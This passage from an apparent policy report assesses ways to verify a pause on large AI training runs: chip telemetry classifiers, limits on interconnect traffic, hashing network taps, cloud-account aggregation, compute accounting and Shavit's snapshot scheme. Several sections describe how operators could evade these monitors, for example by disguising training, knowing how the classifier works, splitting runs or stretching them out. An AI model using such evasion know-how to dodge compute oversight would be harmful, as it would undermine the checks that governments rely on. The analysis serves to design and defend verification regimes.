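Two nodes would probably escape notice at either rate. For 170 nodes, the result depends heavily on the assumption that each is detected independently. If the nodes were so similar that monitors would recognise either all of them or none, a 1 per cent yearly chance of detecting each node would give only a 2 per cent chance of finding any over two years, instead of 97 per cent. On the other hand, one technician who serviced many sites could expose most of the network at once.

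## Tests of whether monitors can tell training from permitted work

A covert project that misused declared chips would have to hide only the kind of work it did, not the site. A pause would leave many uses of AI chips legal, such as answering chatbot requests, running scientific simulations, rendering films and mining cryptocurrency. Small-scale research would also continue under the MIRI draft, which requires no approval for runs of up to 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a busy chip is doing, and operators would want them to do so without seeing customers' data or the code and weights of commercial models.

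### How training differs from other work

To answer a request, which is called inference, a model passes data forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). That ratio alone is little help to an inspector, because a power meter doesn't show how much text the chip is processing.

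The pattern over time is more informative than a single measurement. Training repeats the same steps thousands of times, so power use and memory traffic tend to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Memory use also climbs at the start, as the chip makes room for gradients and other working data, and then levels off. Inference for the public tends to come in bursts as requests arrive. A single measurement can miss these differences. When Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, 101 had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic typical of training.

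Training also needs far more communication between servers than inference does, because copies of a model that train together have to exchange gradients. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each group of chips would exchange roughly 100 gigabytes a second with the others. A group of 72 chips doing inference would need about one megabyte a second, 100,000 times less. The difference is smaller for reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference.

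### A laboratory test of classification

Rahman, who also built MIRI's simulator of distributed training, and Tajdari tested how well a monitor could sort jobs into categories with very little information. Their classifier reads nine measurements from each chip once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Nvidia chips have reported all nine since the Pascal generation of 2016. Reading them doesn't slow the chip down, whereas a more detailed method makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

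The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, from the A100 to the B200, including three consumer models:

| Kind of work | Runs | What the runs included |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image and language models with up to 70 billion parameters; 421 of the runs were disguised |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, image recognition, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle chips |

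The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second samples as training or other work. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training and misclassified 3.1 per cent of the other work as training. Five-second samples worked almost as well. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the classifier's training data, it still got at least 99 per cent of the samples from that chip right. This is encouraging for older chips, though they tested nothing older than the A100. A classifier trained on a single consumer chip model often got fewer than half the samples from data-centre chips right.

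With uncooperative operators, accuracy still averaged about 95 per cent on kinds of disguise that were new to the classifier, but it fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the operator knew how the classifier worked.

These results come from laboratory tests on single servers with at most eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari did not test clusters of thousands of chips or inference systems that serve many users at once. Their list of training categories also omits reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap given how much compute developers now spend on it. The results also assume that the nine measurements are genuine. A cloud company can read its own chips and report on a customer, but if the owner of the chips is the suspect, inspectors need hardware that prevents the owner from altering the readings. Rahman and Tajdari did not build that hardware.

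### Limiting and recording the flow of data

Monitors could also restrict communication between servers so that training a model across them becomes impractical. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype with two servers, each holding two A100s. Ordinary training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of one megabyte a second, peaking at 700 kilobytes. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a real system would have to allow for that.

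They also tried DiLoCo, which exchanges updates only occasionally. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The prototype still flagged the run because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. They did not test reinforcement learning or the successors to DiLoCo that need less traffic. Their monitor was software on the operator's own machines, and they acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify its reports.

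In principle, an operator could accept a slower connection and train for longer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that a reasonable limit on connection speed would make training about 100 times slower, turning a three-month run into a 25-year one. If 9 per cent of the working chips failed each year, about a tenth would still work at the end.

A limit on communication between groups of chips does not prevent training inside one group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s supply 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, so one group could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in seven and a half months without using the slow link. It would need more than 600 years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP at which the looser proposals by Miotti and Aguirre ban training. Limits on communication therefore suit a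 pause that forbids only the largest runs. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also need to know what each group was doing.

Recording a data centre's traffic would give inspectors more to check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Inspectors can later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which a secure facility checks without showing it to them. The operator could not substitute innocent data, because it would produce a different hash.

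The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending the results of forbidden training out over the network. It would not prevent the training itself inside the building. Stored records would be especially useful against slow projects, since inspectors could check data from years earlier. The device is still only a design, but it could fit existing data centres of 100,000 chips or more. The researchers expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version.

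Taps on the links between chips inside a cluster would reveal more about the computation, but they would have to handle much more traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several unanswered questions, including whether the optical signal stays strong enough after a splitter divides it and whether factories could make enough of the hardware in time. It recommends starting with a demonstration on an inference-only system.

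### Training split between cloud accounts

A customer could rent chips from several cloud companies so that no single company saw a large training run. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a report. The paper proposes a way to detect this but includes no experiments.

In Seferis and Fist's scheme, a cloud company flags any job that exceeds a limit on total operations, speed or communication between servers. It then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, whether they run one after another or run at the same time and exchange data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer. The limit for a single job has to be well below the legal threshold, because otherwise the parts of a split training run would not be flagged and added up. Seferis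 and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10²⁴ FLOP if the law applies from 10²⁶. The same ratio under the MIRI draft would mean flagging jobs from 10²² FLOP, which is where the draft starts to require reports.

This works only if companies know who their customers are and share what they know. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise concludes that cloud companies would probably need a common platform for sharing information. Seferis and Fist think fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, so agreement among them should be practical. They name training on separate accounts that exchange almost no data as one case in which their scheme would fail.

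Seferis and Fist also assume that developers want a model within about 18 months, and they treat a delay of three years or more as "effectively safe" because the rest of the field will have moved on. But under a pause the rest of the field may stand still, and a model that took five years to train could be the most capable in the world. A speed limit that stretched a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to three years would still allow about 2,700 H100s to work at 40 per cent utilisation. The check on total operations could still catch the run, but only if companies kept their records and kept adding them up throughout the pause. The scheme also offers little protection against a government that controls the cloud companies.

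### Compute accounting

While classification sorts individual jobs, compute accounting checks that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done, leaving no room for an undeclared one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a version in which cloud companies would calculate each customer's total compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, utilisation and active time, then compare the sum of all jobs with the chip-hours billed.

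Rival governments would not accept each other's billing records as proof. Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator keep a record of everything its chips did. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared jobs in a separate data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The operator would then show that the chip-hours left over after the declared jobs were too few for a forbidden training run.

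How few is too few depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose that inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the work of a million H100-equivalents. The remaining 1 per cent is 10,000 chips, and in a year at 40 per cent utilisation they supply:

10,000 × 1.25 × 10²² = 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 125 times the MIRI draft's training limit and a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. Smaller fleets leave much less room:

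| H100-equivalents in the fleet | FLOP from 1% of it in a year | Share that reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 × 10²³ | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 0.08% |
| 1 million | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 0.008% |

A covert project that ran for four years would need only a quarter of the share in the last column. Inspectors who judged each year separately could accept every discrepancy even though the total exceeded the limit.

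Nobody can currently account for a large fleet's use to within 0.008 per cent. Faults and restarts alone can take up several per cent of the time, as they did in the job on about 32,000 chips. Baker and colleagues found no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside sensors such as power meters. If inspectors estimated the utilisation of a million H100s at 40 per cent when it was 41, they would miss 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the operator declares a run as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would need to establish whether repetition explained the difference.

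A covert project might not be able to use the unexplained work. That work could consist of short gaps on thousands of chips, which the project would have to combine into a training run without triggering the other monitors. Even so, accounting alone seems adequate only for detecting frontier-scale runs or for use in fairly small data centres.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making the declarations more reliable by adding an extra processor beside each AI chip. The processor would issue a receipt for every job, recording which data the chip had processed and how. The proposal leaves open how to stop operators from disguising the results of undeclared computation as ordinary training data.

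### Shavit's design of 2023

Many of these ideas go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and influential plan for monitoring chips. Occasionally, at random times, each chip would save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and store a hash of the snapshot. Developers would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and check that the recorded training runs could have produced those weights. They would also inspect the chips for signs of tampering.

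A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run had passed the legal limit. Suppose that a project uses N of the world's C chips for a year after that point, and that inspectors check n chips. With a snapshot every ten days on average and monthly rounds of inspection, about 95 per cent of the chips involved would hold evidence, so:

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − 0.95 × N/C)ⁿ

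Inspectors would need to check only about 1,200 of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a project with 40,000 of them. To have the same chance of catching a project with 80, enough to supply 10²⁴ FLOP a year, they would need to check about 600,000. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking 600,000 would take up to 600 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

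Training for longer on fewer chips hardly helps the evader in this design, because the run faces more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that stretching a run raises its chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent.

Shavit pointed out two large gaps in the plan. The first was that chips are used for much besides training, and he knew of no straightforward way to tell which jobs should leave snapshots, so some chips would have to be exempt. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier may partly fill that gap. The second was that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the security features the plan required.

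### What to do about older chips

Those features matter for almost every kind of monitoring that relies on the chip itself. Attestation requires a chip to have a protected secret key for signing its statements and a way to prove that it started with approved software. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical for Hopper and Blackwell chips, and the company's white paper on secure AI covers the same two generations. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official as saying that Blackwell chips have more attestation features than Hopper or Ampere, the A100's generation, and that the company is looking at options for the two older generations.

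| Chip | Reports the nine measurements | Included in the 2026 classification test | Covered by Nvidia's attestation guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Yes | No | No |
| A100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| H100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Inspectors can therefore easily take readings from an A100 or V100, but they would have trouble proving them accurate. Even newer chips may not satisfy a suspicious government. Shavit warns that anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections.

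External monitors are one remedy. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add network taps and power sensors to existing chips, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one kind of add-on processor would take less than two years to design and test. Rahman and Tajdari found some evidence that simple equipment can help when they compared a chip's reported power with readings from an ordinary smart plug on one desktop computer. During normal jobs, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, and the plug also picked up activity elsewhere in the computer that the chip's readings missed. But if each server needs its own monitor, V100s would need about eight times as many monitors as H100s for the same computing power.

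Governments could instead move old chips into a few supervised buildings, as the MIRI draft proposes. This could start sooner, because guards, cameras and visits need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technical tools. But relocation mainly keeps chips from disappearing. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were computing, and their constant presence could expose more of the owner's secrets than a sealed device would.

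Retiring old chips removes the problem permanently if inspectors watch them being destroyed. The cost is modest for the oldest chips. At $31,000 for an H100, a government could replace the computing power of a V100 for about $3,900 and that of an A100 for about $9,700. The replacement would also use less electricity and support attestation. Retirement makes most sense for V100s, while A100s may be worth monitoring or moving. None of these measures would cover old chips that their owners had never declared.

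### The false-alarm problem

Nearly all work on declared chips would be lawful, so most alarms from even an accurate monitor would be false. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, more than half the runs were training, and 97 per cent of the samples that the classifier labelled as training were correctly labelled. If only one sample in a thousand were training, about 3 per cent of those labels would be correct. A data centre with 1,000 chips produces 2.9 million 30-second samples a day, and at the measured error rate the classifier would mislabel about 88,000 lawful ones as training. Monitors would have to combine samples over hours or days before raising an alarm. That removes random errors, but an unusual lawful job can still look suspicious for as long as it runs.

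Suppose that the combined system watches 10,000 lawful sites and five covert ones. It detects 90 per cent of covert sites and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of lawful ones. On average there would be 4.5 real alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
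|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 4.5 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4.5 | 82% |

Repeating the test produces more true and false alarms. If the system gave an independent result every month, it would almost certainly catch all five covert sites within a year, but it would also raise a false alarm at about 1,100 lawful ones. Adding a different kind of check would help more. If the second method had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would clear 99 of the 100 false alarms and confirm about four of the real ones, so 80 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. The gain would be smaller if the same unusual but lawful jobs triggered false alarms in both methods.

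A national regulator could manage about a hundred extra inspections a year. But between rival powers, each inspection could cause a dispute, and no government could sensibly respond with sanctions or sabotage to alarms that were wrong 96 times in 100. The MIRI draft would also require operators to switch off chips if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, so lawful businesses would lose the use of their chips when monitors made mistakes.

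Better technology can reduce the number of doubtful cases, but governments still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, compares this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side wanted some right to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements rather than figures from technical experts. Each depended on how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying it would risk by letting inspectors in.

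The same trade-off applies to AI data centres. Records that show whether a run stayed below the limit could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power or which sites do military work. Daley argues that better analysis would help but would also worsen this problem, because each side could infer more secrets from the same records.

The two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later in 1963 did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from natural events. Negotiators of a compute pause could make a similar compromise by banning only the runs that monitors can reliably detect, which would require setting the limit far above 10²⁴ FLOP.
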